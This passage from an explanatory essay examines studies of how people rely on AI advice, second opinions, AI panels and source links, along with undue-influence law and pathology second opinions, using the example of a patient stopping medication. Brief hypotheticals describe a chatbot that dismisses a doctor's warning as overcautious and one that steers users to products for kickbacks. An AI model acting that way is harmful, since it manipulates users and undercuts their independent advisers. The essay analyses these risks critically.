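The 31 people whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI accepted 47% of its wrong advice, compared with 61% for similar people who had no button, and they did not reject significantly more of its correct advice. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the people without the button, a difference that could be due to chance. The 44 people whose second opinions mostly disagreed with the AI also accepted less of its wrong advice, but they rejected more of its correct advice.

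These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the researchers assigned the button at random but participants chose whether to press it. Suppose that 34 of every 100 people are careful readers who accept wrong advice 47% of the time, and the other 66 accept it 68% of the time. If only the careful readers press the button, they will accept 47% of wrong advice, while a group without the button will accept 61% on average. This 14-point difference is the same as in the experiment, even though the button in this example changes nobody's behaviour.

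The researchers tried to correct for this by matching each person who asked with someone from the group without a button who was similar in age, education, programming knowledge and other traits. They also matched people on a short test of reflective thinking, which may partly measure carefulness. But matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded, such as how much a person already doubted the AI.

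We can avoid the problem by comparing everyone who had the button with everyone who did not, because participants were assigned to those groups at random. In that comparison, over-reliance did not fall significantly and under-reliance rose. The people who asked may still have benefited, since a drop of 14 points among a third of the participants would lower the average by only about 5 points. The rise in under-reliance is harder to explain, because most people never pressed the button. Perhaps being offered a second opinion makes people think the AI needs checking.

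If asking for a second opinion helped, it was probably not because people knew when to ask. In the more successful group, those who used the button asked on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. About 73% of their requests were therefore for reviews the AI got right, slightly below the 75% expected if they had asked at random.

The patient faces a similar difficulty, because she has less reason to call the pharmacist when the chatbot's schedule for stopping her medicine sounds competent than when it sounds odd. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, an invented answer often stopped people from admitting that they didn't know.

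### Panels of one, three or five

With more than one extra opinion, people can also see how many advisers are on each side. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people recruited through a Japanese website advice from one or more AIs. Each AI was a decision tree, not a chatbot. A decision tree is a simple program that sorts cases using a series of questions, such as how many hours a week a person works. The researchers chose trees that were each right on 35 of 50 test cases (70%) and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write an explanation for each verdict.

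In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. For each, they made a first prediction, read the verdicts of one, three or five advisers, then made a final prediction. Their first predictions were right about 64% of the time.

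Participants with three advisers were more accurate than those with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. There was no clear difference on reoffending. Participants with five advisers were not significantly more accurate than those with one on any task, although the difference on dating was close to significant. These results do not show that five advisers are worse than three. The gains were small, at most two more correct predictions out of 50. Always copying one adviser would have given 70% accuracy, which is higher than the 68% median on dating with three advisers.

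The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer when it contradicted their first prediction. In each pair, the first figure is for majorities that were right and the second for majorities that were wrong.

| Advisers against the first prediction | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 59% / 51% | 36% / 27% | 42% / 44% |
| Two of three | 46% / 40% | 31% / 25% | 37% / 35% |
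| Three of three | 90% / 79% | 54% / 58% | 59% / 68% |
| Three of five | 31% / 32% | 22% / 16% | 24% / 33% |
| Four of five | 80% / 49% | 35% / 50% | 43% / 38% |
| Five of five | 99% / 80% | 68% / 42% | 63% / 56% |

When all three advisers agreed, most people gave up their first prediction even if it had been right. On reoffending and dating, they switched slightly more often when the panel was wrong than when it was right. Tsuchiya and Baba call this over-reliance and attribute it partly to pressure to conform. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people gave an obviously wrong answer on 37% of trials because everyone else in the room had given it. One participant in Tsuchiya and Baba's study wrote that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring". Others said they had treated the majority as more likely to be correct, so they had a reason to follow it besides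 pressure.

It was often sensible to follow a unanimous panel more readily than a divided one, because the trees' majority was more accurate when they all agreed. Agreement depended on the trees' own judgments, and the researchers did not assign it at random. People who followed a unanimous panel still risked being misled when the whole panel was wrong.

A single dissenter made people more willing to keep their own answer. When four of five advisers contradicted them instead of all five, the share who switched fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. On income it fell from 88% to 74%, a drop that could be due to chance. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that AI panels should show minority views because these views make people reconsider.

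But the dissenter did not clearly make people more accurate. On reoffending, people who first disagreed with the majority ended up right in 67% of cases when the panel was unanimous and in 37% when one adviser dissented. Judging by the table, this is apparently because the dissenter made them much less likely to accept a right majority's answer but no less likely to accept a wrong one's. The figures for wrong majorities are unreliable, because five advisers who are each right 70% of the time are seldom all wrong together. Still, there is little evidence here that a lone dissenter protects people specifically from bad advice.

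People also seem to have given too little weight to narrow majorities. If advisers are independent and equally accurate, a three-to-two vote should count for as much as one adviser alone. When predicting income, people switched 54% of the time after disagreeing with a single adviser, but only 30% of the time after disagreeing with three out of five. Some of that caution may have been justified, since the trees probably split on harder cases. Confidence also fell after a three-to-two split on income and reoffending, and final predictions on all three tasks were no more accurate than first ones.

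A smaller study in the same paper, with another 88 people, gave the three advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. This did not detectably change accuracy or how often people followed the majority. The advisers' agreement seems to have mattered more than whether they looked human.

### Agreement inside one system

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI system shows people several verdicts from the same model. In the experiment, 240 adults in Germany and Austria judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Every participant saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two.

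The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement between the partial verdicts therefore didn't make the overall verdict more likely to be right. The table shows how often people followed the overall verdict.

| | Partial verdicts hidden | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agreed: right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
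| Partial verdicts agreed: wrong advice accepted | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Partial verdicts disagreed: right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Partial verdicts disagreed: wrong advice accepted | 53.8% | 53.3% |

When people saw that the partial verdicts agreed, they were more willing to follow the AI, including when it was wrong. Seeing disagreement had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that the display would help most when it revealed a conflict.

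Participants may have been reasonable to take comfort in agreement. They had not been told it was uninformative, it often is informative in other systems, and they never learned which verdicts were right. They were also about 4 percentage points more accurate overall when they saw that the partial verdicts agreed. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 62% to 67% for the groups, so people were trusting it too little on the whole. The display partly corrected this, but it also made them catch fewer errors.

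These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose participants ignored agreement and reacted strongly to disagreement. The kind of disagreement may explain the difference. In the film experiments, another source contradicted the AI's final answer. In the car experiment, the model had seen both the photographs and the specifications, so its final answer had apparently already taken the conflict into account, and a person could reasonably think the conflict had been resolved. The patient might react the same way if a chatbot mentioned that two of its sources disagreed before confidently telling her to stop.

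### Correlation neglect

The photograph verdict and the specification verdict came from the same model, so the same error about car prices could have affected both. Treating dependent sources as if they were independent is called correlation neglect. The patient would make this mistake if she read the same two-week schedule on three websites and felt three times as sure, without considering that the sites might all have copied it from one leaflet.

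Psychologists have found that people often fail to favour independent sources, even though agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement among dependent ones. In a study by Alister and colleagues (2025), only 23% of participants consistently preferred a consensus among independent sources to one among dependent sources. The other 77% did not necessarily prefer dependent sources, since they include anyone who usually, but not always, preferred the independent consensus.

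Telling people to count only support from independent sources may not be enough. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants who had been told this still gave credit to sources that relied on one another.

People may neglect correlation between sources because they don't think to ask where each source got its answer, or because they have no way to find out. Another possible reason is that they think a claim many people repeat has survived more checking, which is true only if some of those people would have caught a mistake.

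The error can be large with chatbots. If the patient assumes that the two leading chatbots from the earlier example are independent, she will expect them to be wrong in about one in 130 of the cases where they agree. The real figure is about one in 20. If she would accept a one in 50 risk of a dangerous schedule, she would stop when the chatbots agreed, even though the real risk is higher than she would accept.

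Correlation neglect could also affect whom she asks. If agreement from another chatbot seems as reassuring as agreement from a pharmacist who works from different records, she will naturally choose the chatbot, because it is free and answers immediately.

### Do links to sources help?

Many chatbots now add links to web pages meant to support their answers. A link gives people something outside the answer to check, though it is not quite a second opinion, because the chatbot usually chooses it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links reduce over-reliance.

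In one experiment, 308 American adults answered eight two-choice questions whose answers most people would not know, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves.

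| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, whereas an explanation alone made them accept more of both. None of the second opinions in the film experiments worked as well as the links. Accuracy was low because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had answered incorrectly.

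People opened at least one link on only 22% to 28% of the answers that had them. When there was no explanation, people opened links 28% of the time, and including links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points overall. If links had no effect when left closed, opening them must have reduced acceptance by about 36 points.

Even unopened links may have made answers seem more credible. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people accepted its answer less often if links were present, but their average confidence in their final answer was higher, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9 without links.

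The links in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the AI search engine Perplexity and checked that they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Although they had asked Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, the pages it returned tended to contain the right information. The paper cites other research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made claims that their sources did not support. People also seem to open links far less often in ordinary use than in this experiment, if the figure of fewer than 1% for Google's AI summaries is representative.

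Explanations may make people less likely to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked non-experts to judge claims with help from an AI fact-checker and let them inspect the evidence behind its verdicts. Participants used the evidence in every version of the experiment, but less often when the AI also explained its verdict in ordinary language. They turned to it when an explanation seemed incomplete or flawed. They also tried to work out how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had deliberately hidden who wrote them.

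People can sometimes find a flaw in an explanation without knowing the subject. In the experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. The other nine explanations contained no contradictions, so careful reading would not have revealed their errors.

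By opening a link to the chatbot's source, the patient can find out whether the chatbot misread it, for instance if the page gives "two months" and the chatbot gave "two weeks". But if the source itself is wrong, such as an outdated leaflet, it will match the chatbot's answer, and she may feel that she has checked it.

### Conditions that nobody in these studies tested

None of these experiments separates the effect of independence from the effect of accuracy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, where workers who agreed with the AI more often were also more accurate, and their errors overlapped more with the AI's. A cleaner test would use two second advisers, each right 80% of the time, with one sharing most of the AI's errors and the other few. Some participants would learn which was which. This test would show whether people catch more errors with an independent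 adviser and whether they know to prefer one.

The advisers also had little chance to persuade anyone, because they were strangers giving one-word verdicts. People can have a conversation with a chatbot or a doctor, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that conversation makes a large difference to how much people follow an AI. Lu and colleagues note that people might respond differently to an adviser they know and trust. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years may give his warning much more weight than the film reviewers gave to another worker's opinion, and she may be right to do so.

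Most of the tasks required no expertise either. Anyone can read a film review or form an impression of a used car, so participants could use their own judgement when two advisers disagreed. The patient cannot do that with a schedule for stopping her medicine. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of at most one dollar for those who read film reviews. Lu and colleagues expect people to think harder when the stakes are high. More careful thought might help people make better use of a disagreement, or it might only make them more anxious about it.

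In all five papers, the researchers supplied the extra opinions or evidence, though participants sometimes had to press a button to see them. The experiments therefore cannot show how many people would look for another opinion unprompted, or whether they would choose one independent of the first.

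## How must independent advice be arranged if it is to correct the first adviser?

In the experiments on second opinions, researchers supplied the extra advice and measured what people did with it. Judges and doctors have had to decide who should give the second opinion, what that person should see first, and which decisions justify the expense. English courts have dealt with such questions since at least the early nineteenth century, in disputes over property that people gave away or put at risk for someone they trusted. Pathologists face the same questions whenever they are unsure about a biopsy.

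### Trust and undue influence

English courts can undo a gift or contract that one person obtained through undue influence over another. Undue influence includes threats, but it also includes cases in which one person trusted another to look after her affairs and he used that trust for his own benefit. A leading modern authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals together.

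Abuse of trust is hard to prove because it usually happens in private. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other four judges supported, explained that if someone shows that she trusted another person with her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the court may infer undue influence unless the other side produces evidence against it. In some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, she need not prove the trust, because courts presume that one side has influence over the other. She must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation. A patient's gift of chocolates to her doctor at Christmas does not, but if she gives him her house, he will have to show that she did so freely.

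A person accused of undue influence might defend a transaction by proving that the other party took outside advice beforehand. Lord Nicholls accepted that such advice normally makes people understand what they are about to do, but added that a person may understand a transaction fully and still be acting under someone else's influence. Whether the advice had an "emancipating effect" is a question of fact in each case.

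Independent advice can therefore inform a person without making her less dependent on the first adviser. Suppose the patient has consulted the chatbot every day for a year. Her doctor explains that stopping her medicine over two weeks could cause seizures, and she could repeat his explanation accurately. That evening she asks the chatbot whether he is being overcautious. It says that he probably is, so she stops the medicine despite knowing the risk.

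The chatbot may be the more accurate adviser, so relying on it is not wrong in itself. But she relies on it too much if nothing the doctor could have said, however good his evidence, would have changed her mind.

### What the courts ask of the adviser

Most of the appeals in *Etridge* concerned wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. The banks did not want to explain the risks to the wives, so they asked a solicitor to confirm in writing that he had done so. The wives' lawyers argued that this advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade, and that the banks knew it. Lord Nicholls said the quality of the advice was the most disturbing feature of some of the cases. The Law Society's *Undue influence* likewise attributes many negligence claims to solicitors who treated their role as little more than a formality.

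The House of Lords set out the minimum a solicitor should do. He must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and explain in plain language what the documents mean and what she could lose, including her home. He should discuss how large the debt is and whether the couple could repay it from other assets. He must tell her that the decision is hers alone, and check that she wants to go ahead before he confirms anything to the bank. The bank must send him the relevant financial information, so that he need not rely on the husband's account.

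The Court of Appeal had required more, holding that the solicitor must satisfy himself that the wife is free from improper influence and otherwise refuse to act for her. Lord Nicholls rejected this as a general rule because solicitors are poorly equipped to investigate a marriage, many wives would resent the questions, and the cost would be out of proportion to what he presumed was a small minority of abuses. The solicitor does not have to approve of the transaction, and a wife who understands the risk may take it against his advice. He should refuse to continue only if she is obviously being grievously wronged.

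He also allowed the same solicitor to act for both husband and wife, provided his duties to them do not conflict. A separate solicitor might give the wife more single-minded attention, but would often add significantly to the bill. So the rules ensure that a wife receives an explanation, but only reduce the chance that her husband has decided for her. That compromise is easier to defend if abuse is rare, but Auchmuty's feminist alternative judgment, *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, stresses that undue influence in mortgage transactions "happens a lot". Even so, bankers and solicitors have worked with the *Etridge* rules for almost 25 years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Undue influence and joint borrowers* (2025).

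### Could a chatbot exert undue influence?

Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, raise the same concern about AI services that combine expertise with personal data about the user. They point out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between people, but an AI is not sentient and pursues purposes people have defined for it.

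The difficulty may be smaller than it looks. Lord Nicholls declined to list the relationships that count, and said the test is whether one party has placed enough trust in the other. In the *Etridge* cases, the husband had the influence but a third party, the bank, held the security. A developer could similarly gain from a user's trust in its chatbot, most clearly if the chatbot steered the user towards an expensive supplement because the manufacturer paid the developer. The patient's decision to stop her tablets is different because it involves no gift or contract for a court to undo, but she can still use the doctrine to work out what to look for in a second adviser.

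Another proposal is to make companies answerable for the trust their systems invite by treating them as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must by law put another person's interests first. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed more than a decade ago that digital platforms should owe their users this kind of duty. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the idea failed because people do not entrust a platform with a defined task as they do an adviser. But AI systems that companies market as advisers or therapists do invite that kind of trust.

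Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. Where these create a fiduciary relationship, the company that deploys the system would owe users three duties. The duty of loyalty would forbid taking kickbacks and exploiting users' emotional reliance. The duty of care would require competence suited to what the system was built to do and can do. The duty of confidentiality would protect what users tell it. Companies could not escape these duties through standard terms of service.

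These duties would give the patient more reason to trust the motives of the chatbot's developer, but they would do much less to justify trusting the chatbot's answer. A chatbot that loyally serves her interests may still have learned its schedule from an outdated leaflet. The duty of care is more relevant to her problem, but it might require little of a general-purpose chatbot asked about an unusual combination of medicines, and neither duty would provide a second opinion.

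Marks thinks common-law courts could begin this work without new legislation. But Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* found significant legal gaps in all four scenarios it considered, including one in which an assistant gives incorrect advice to people making housing or benefits claims.

### Twelve ways to check a biopsy

There is better evidence from medicine on how often a second opinion corrects the first. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists, each of whom had examined slides from 60 of the study's 240 breast biopsies without seeing anyone else's diagnoses. The pathologists sorted the biopsies into four categories of increasing severity: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma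 in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Three experienced specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each of the 240 biopsies.

The researchers then simulated second opinions by combining these diagnoses. If two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, a third examined the slide and the majority diagnosis stood. If all three differed, the researchers took the middle diagnosis. The table shows how often the result differed from the specialists' diagnosis under some of the strategies. A high-volume pathologist is one who handles at least ten breast biopsies a week.

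| Strategy | Diagnoses that were wrong |
|---|---|
| One pathologist | 24.7% |
| Second opinion only if the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Second opinion if the first pathologist wants one or laboratory policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Second opinion on every case | 18.1% |
| One high-volume pathologist | 21.5% |
| Second opinion on every case, high-volume pathologists only | 14.3% |

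Checking every case reduced the rate of diagnoses that were too severe from 9.9% to 6.0%, and the rate of those that were not severe enough from 14.8% to 12.1%. Two or three pathologists of mixed experience also did better than one high-volume pathologist.

Second opinions helped least where the category itself was hard to recognise. Single pathologists got 52.2% of atypia cases wrong, and no strategy brought this below 34%. Part of the improvement on atypia may come from the tie-breaking rule, which takes the middle diagnosis when all three pathologists disagree, as they did on 12% of the atypia cases. If one pathologist calls an atypia slide benign, another atypia and a third carcinoma in situ, the middle diagnosis is atypia, which is correct.

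Most American laboratories require a second opinion when the first diagnosis is invasive cancer. In the simulation, this policy helped only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance. Pathologists misclassified only 3.9% of invasive cancers with a single opinion, so most errors involved other diagnoses. Elmore and colleagues caution that the policy may still be worthwhile because so much depends on the diagnosis.

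By contrast, getting a second opinion only when the first pathologist wanted one or policy required it achieved about five sixths of the improvement from checking every case. Pathologists made more mistakes on the cases they were unsure about, so their doubts helped show when a second opinion was needed. People in the film-review experiment didn't seem to know when to ask.

These error rates are higher than in ordinary practice because the researchers included many difficult cases and showed only one slide for each. They did not study whether patients ended up healthier, or compare pathologists who knew the first diagnosis with those who did not. The simulation therefore shows that independent readings help, but not how much less they would help if the second pathologist saw the first diagnosis.

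### When the doctor and the AI disagree

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) ask whether the second opinion could instead come from an AI that makes its own diagnosis from the same evidence as the doctor. Under their "rule of disagreement", the doctor makes a diagnosis first and then consults the AI. If the AI agrees, nothing more is needed, but if it contradicts the doctor, another doctor must give an opinion.

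Kempt and Nagel base their argument on how doctors resolve disputes. Two doctors who disagree can each explain how they weighed the evidence, and one may persuade the other. An AI may be very accurate, but it does not reach its diagnosis through reasons that the doctor can challenge. If they disagree, the doctor must either accept a diagnosis she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to asking a colleague who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the first doctor should not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

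The comparison is more apt for responsibility than for truth. If the colleague was usually right, his diagnosis is still good evidence after his death, and the sensible response is to look further, as the rule requires. A modern chatbot would give reasons and answer objections, but its explanation may not show how it reached its conclusion, so another doctor's judgement would still be useful.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justification too. A doctor and an AI might reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and the doctor cannot tell which if the AI is opaque. They argue that a consistent version of the rule would require another doctor whether the first doctor and the AI agree or disagree. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did without the AI, which they consider a strong reason to reject the rule.

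How serious the objection is depends on whether the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose again that there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, this time diagnoses, and that an AI gets 90% of them right and the first doctor 80%. When they disagree, a second doctor decides. He is right 80% of the time, and his errors are independent of both the AI's and the first doctor's. The table compares a case in which the first doctor's errors are independent of the AI's with one in which the two make more of the same errors.

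| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements that go to the second doctor | 260 | 180 |
| Shared errors that the rule misses | 20 | 60 |
| Final diagnoses that are right | 928 | 904 |

The AI alone would be right 900 times. When the advisers' errors overlap, the rule requires fewer second opinions and so looks efficient, but it loses nearly all of its benefit.

If the errors were independent, asking the second doctor about the agreed cases as well would mean another 740 opinions. He would object to 160 of the agreed diagnoses, but only 16 of those diagnoses would be wrong. If the errors overlapped, he would object to 200 diagnoses, of which 48 would be wrong. He would be outvoted two to one every time, so his objections could help only if the doctors examined his reasons. Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement can mislead, but checking every agreement is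 a poor remedy unless there is cause to suspect a shared mistake.

The order of consultation matters too. Kempt and Nagel (2021) acknowledge in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that a doctor who sees the AI's answer first might work backwards to a diagnosis that fits it. They suggest either having the AI respond only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis or relying on doctors' professional ethics. Having the AI respond second seems more dependable, since a doctor may not notice that an answer has influenced her.

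### What the patient should ask for

The patient already has the chatbot's answer, but she can keep it from her doctor until he has reached his own. She might tell him which medicines she takes and what bothers her about them, then ask whether she could stop and how quickly. If she begins with "the chatbot says two weeks is fine", he may only consider whether two weeks sounds reasonable. In a survey by Elmore and colleagues, about half of the pathologists said they typically hide their diagnosis when they ask a colleague for a second opinion.

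The doctor also has to be competent to answer this kind of question, because disagreement from an inaccurate adviser is weak evidence of an error. In the pathology simulation, the largest improvement came when high-volume pathologists checked the work of less experienced ones. So a specialist in her condition, or a pharmacist who often reviews combinations like hers, may be more useful than whichever doctor is available soonest.

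He should examine the evidence himself, including her medical record and her packet of tablets, not just what she typed to the chatbot. In a study by Whorms and colleagues, cited in *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection in Patients*, for example, specialists at a cancer centre re-read breast images from elsewhere and differed from the original interpretation in 16% of cases. The re-reading changed the treatment plan in 7% and revealed further cancers in 4%.

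Once the doctor has given his own answer, she should show him the chatbot's schedule and ask why the two differ. They can then look for a mistake that she can confirm, such as the wrong tablet strength. Waiting until he has answered keeps his opinion independent, but never showing him the schedule would prevent him from finding the error. She should also ask whether he has consulted the same chatbot himself, because that would make his opinion less independent.

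None of this guarantees that the patient will listen. The solicitor in *Etridge* has to see the wife alone and tell her that she has a choice, and the patient could adapt that practice. Before returning to the chatbot, she could write down what she has decided and what evidence would change her mind. If she then asks it about the doctor's advice, she can tell whether its answer contains new evidence or only reassurance. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would reduce dependence on a chatbot, but it takes little effort.

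### Every answer, or only the dangerous ones?

Few people could take every chatbot answer to a doctor. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot 100 health questions a year and it answers 10% of them wrongly. Ten of the questions are high-stakes, and she loses the equivalent of 500 hours to illness and treatment for each of those it gets wrong. She loses three hours for each wrong answer to the other 90. Each consultation takes two hours, and the doctor catches 80% of the errors without rejecting any good advice.

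| Answers checked | Time spent on consultations | Harm prevented, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| The 10 high-stakes ones | 20 hours | 400 hours |
| All 100 | 200 hours | 422 hours |

Checking the 90 minor answers would take 180 hours and save about 22. In general, a check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × harm from the error > cost of the check

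With these figures, she should check any answer that could do more than 25 hours' worth of harm. The threshold would be higher if the doctor sometimes rejected good advice, and lower if the chatbot were less reliable on her kind of question or if she could phone a pharmacist for ten minutes instead of visiting a doctor. Consultation time is only part of the cost to a health system. *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology*, which compares nine strategies using the same 115 pathologists' diagnoses, therefore estimates the cost of care for a year after the biopsy.

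The difficulty is recognising which questions are high-stakes. If she overlooked five of the ten high-stakes questions, she would do better to check everything than to check only the questions she picked. She also cannot use her doubts as a guide, as pathologists can, because a confident answer may remove those doubts.

The House of Lords solved a similar problem for banks by requiring them to take precautions whenever a wife offers security for her husband's debts, whether or not they suspect that he has bullied or misled her. Any bank clerk can recognise this situation. The judges chose this simple test because banks needed to know what the law required of them, even though it covers many marriages in which nothing is wrong.

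The patient could adopt a similar rule and consult a pharmacist or doctor before starting, stopping or changing the dose of a prescribed medicine, however sensible the chatbot's answer seemed. She can apply this rule without knowing any pharmacology, and under it she would have the two-week schedule reviewed even though nothing in it looked wrong. The rule would miss some dangers, such as a new symptom that the chatbot wrongly called harmless, so she would need to add urgent symptoms to it. Even a short list may be too expensive for some patients to follow. Kempt and Nagel make an exception to their own rule where no doctor is available, because the need for care can then outweigh the risk of a wrong diagnosis. But a patient in that position who can safely continue her medicine should usually do so until she can reach someone, since the chatbot's advice to stop still needs checking.

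## What changes when everyone can consult the same few systems at any time?

The patient's neighbour takes the same medicine, and he has asked about stopping it too. If they had each seen a different doctor, comparing the advice would give her a second opinion. But they may well both have asked ChatGPT. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts its weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, about one in seven people alive. More than 300 million people ask it health questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

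OpenAI's other figures suggest that one company gives most of this advice, but they are rough. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as much time in it as in all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total. OpenAI also claimed that people spent four times as much time in ChatGPT as in its largest rival alone, which would leave almost no time for any third app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT handles one search-like query for every five that Google does. OpenAI did not say which Google figure it used, and an older outside estimate was 12%.

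The patient sees her doctor a few times a year, but she can ask the chatbot every night. She may sometimes get advice without asking. OpenAI now offers agents called dots, which Mediasat describes as always on and able to flag changes in a user's email or calendar without a prompt. When Marcoccia and colleagues showed people unrequested advice, almost nobody then said "I don't know".

### The same errors for everyone

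Suppose a million people each ask one yes-or-no question, and there are 1,000 different questions, each asked by 1,000 people. They could all consult one system that gets 5% of the questions wrong and gives everyone the same answer. Or each person could consult a separate expert who is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| | One system | Separate experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who get a wrong answer | 50,000 | 50,000 |
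| Where the errors fall | All 1,000 people on 50 questions | About 50 people on every question |
| Misled people who would hear a different answer from a neighbour with the same question | 0 | 47,500 |
| People still misled if everyone asks two such neighbours and follows the majority | 50,000 | 7,250 |

The expected number of errors is the same whether people consult one system or separate experts. Asking a neighbour would reveal nearly all of the errors if people had consulted separate experts, but none if everyone had used the same system. With separate experts, however, another 47,500 people who had the right answer would hear a wrong one from their neighbour.

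Real advisers fall somewhere between these extremes. Doctors share some errors because they read the same guidelines, and a chatbot's answers vary with chance, the wording of the question and what the user has told it. But two users of one chatbot are probably much closer to the first column than two patients with different doctors are.

The difference is greater when everyone asks the same question. If a million people ask whether they can safely stop a common medicine, a single system might have a 95% chance of misleading nobody and a 5% chance of misleading them all. Separate experts with the same error rate, erring independently, would almost certainly mislead about 50,000. The average harm is the same in both cases if each person's illness is unrelated to anyone else's. But if hospitals could treat 50,000 extra patients and not a million, the average harm would be greater with the single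 system, because some of the people it misled would go untreated.

However, an error that neighbours cannot see may be obvious to someone who collects results. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to stop the patient's medicine. A safe schedule causes seizures in 1% of those who follow it, and a schedule that is too fast causes them in 10%. If one system gives everyone the fast schedule, about 100 people will have seizures instead of ten, and a health authority might well notice. If separate experts give 50 people the fast schedule and the rest the safe one, about 15 will have seizures, and the increase would be easy to miss. Even with 100 cases, the authority would still have to discover that those people had all followed a chatbot's advice.

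### Testing in advance and correcting everyone at once

An adviser shared by millions of people is worth testing far more thoroughly than anyone could test a doctor. iXBT's *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 doctors from 60 countries rated over 600,000 of ChatGPT Health's answers over two years. Their ratings influenced how the system words its recommendations and when it tells people to see a professional. The article adds that such ratings differ from clinical validation, and that nobody has published data on what happened to patients who used the product.

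If 300 million people each asked one health question a week, they would receive 600,000 answers in about 20 minutes. Testing a few thousand well-chosen questions can still give a good estimate of average accuracy, but testers can easily miss a dangerous answer to a rare question. If one question in a million were about a particular combination of medicines, about 300 people would ask it every week, yet a random sample of 600,000 answers would have a 55% chance of containing no answer to it.

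A shared system is also easier to correct. In the example of the million people, if the developer fixed ten of the 50 wrong answers, 10,000 fewer people would get a wrong answer if the same million asked again. With separate experts, someone would have to find and correct 10,000 mistaken experts to achieve the same result.

That advantage depends on somebody noticing the error. People who rely on the system for the answer cannot easily do this, so it falls to those with other evidence, such as a pharmacist with separate records or a doctor who treats the seizures. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that a biased medical AI could make mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised". An update can also introduce a new error for everyone overnight. A correction helps people who ask afterwards, but the patient may already have copied last week's schedule onto her calendar.

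### Have people picked up the models' errors?

The forecasting study that found a correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors also looked for signs that those errors had spread to people. It tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Excluding 154 questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the correlation (0.78). The three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for correlated advisers, though the study gives about 1.3.

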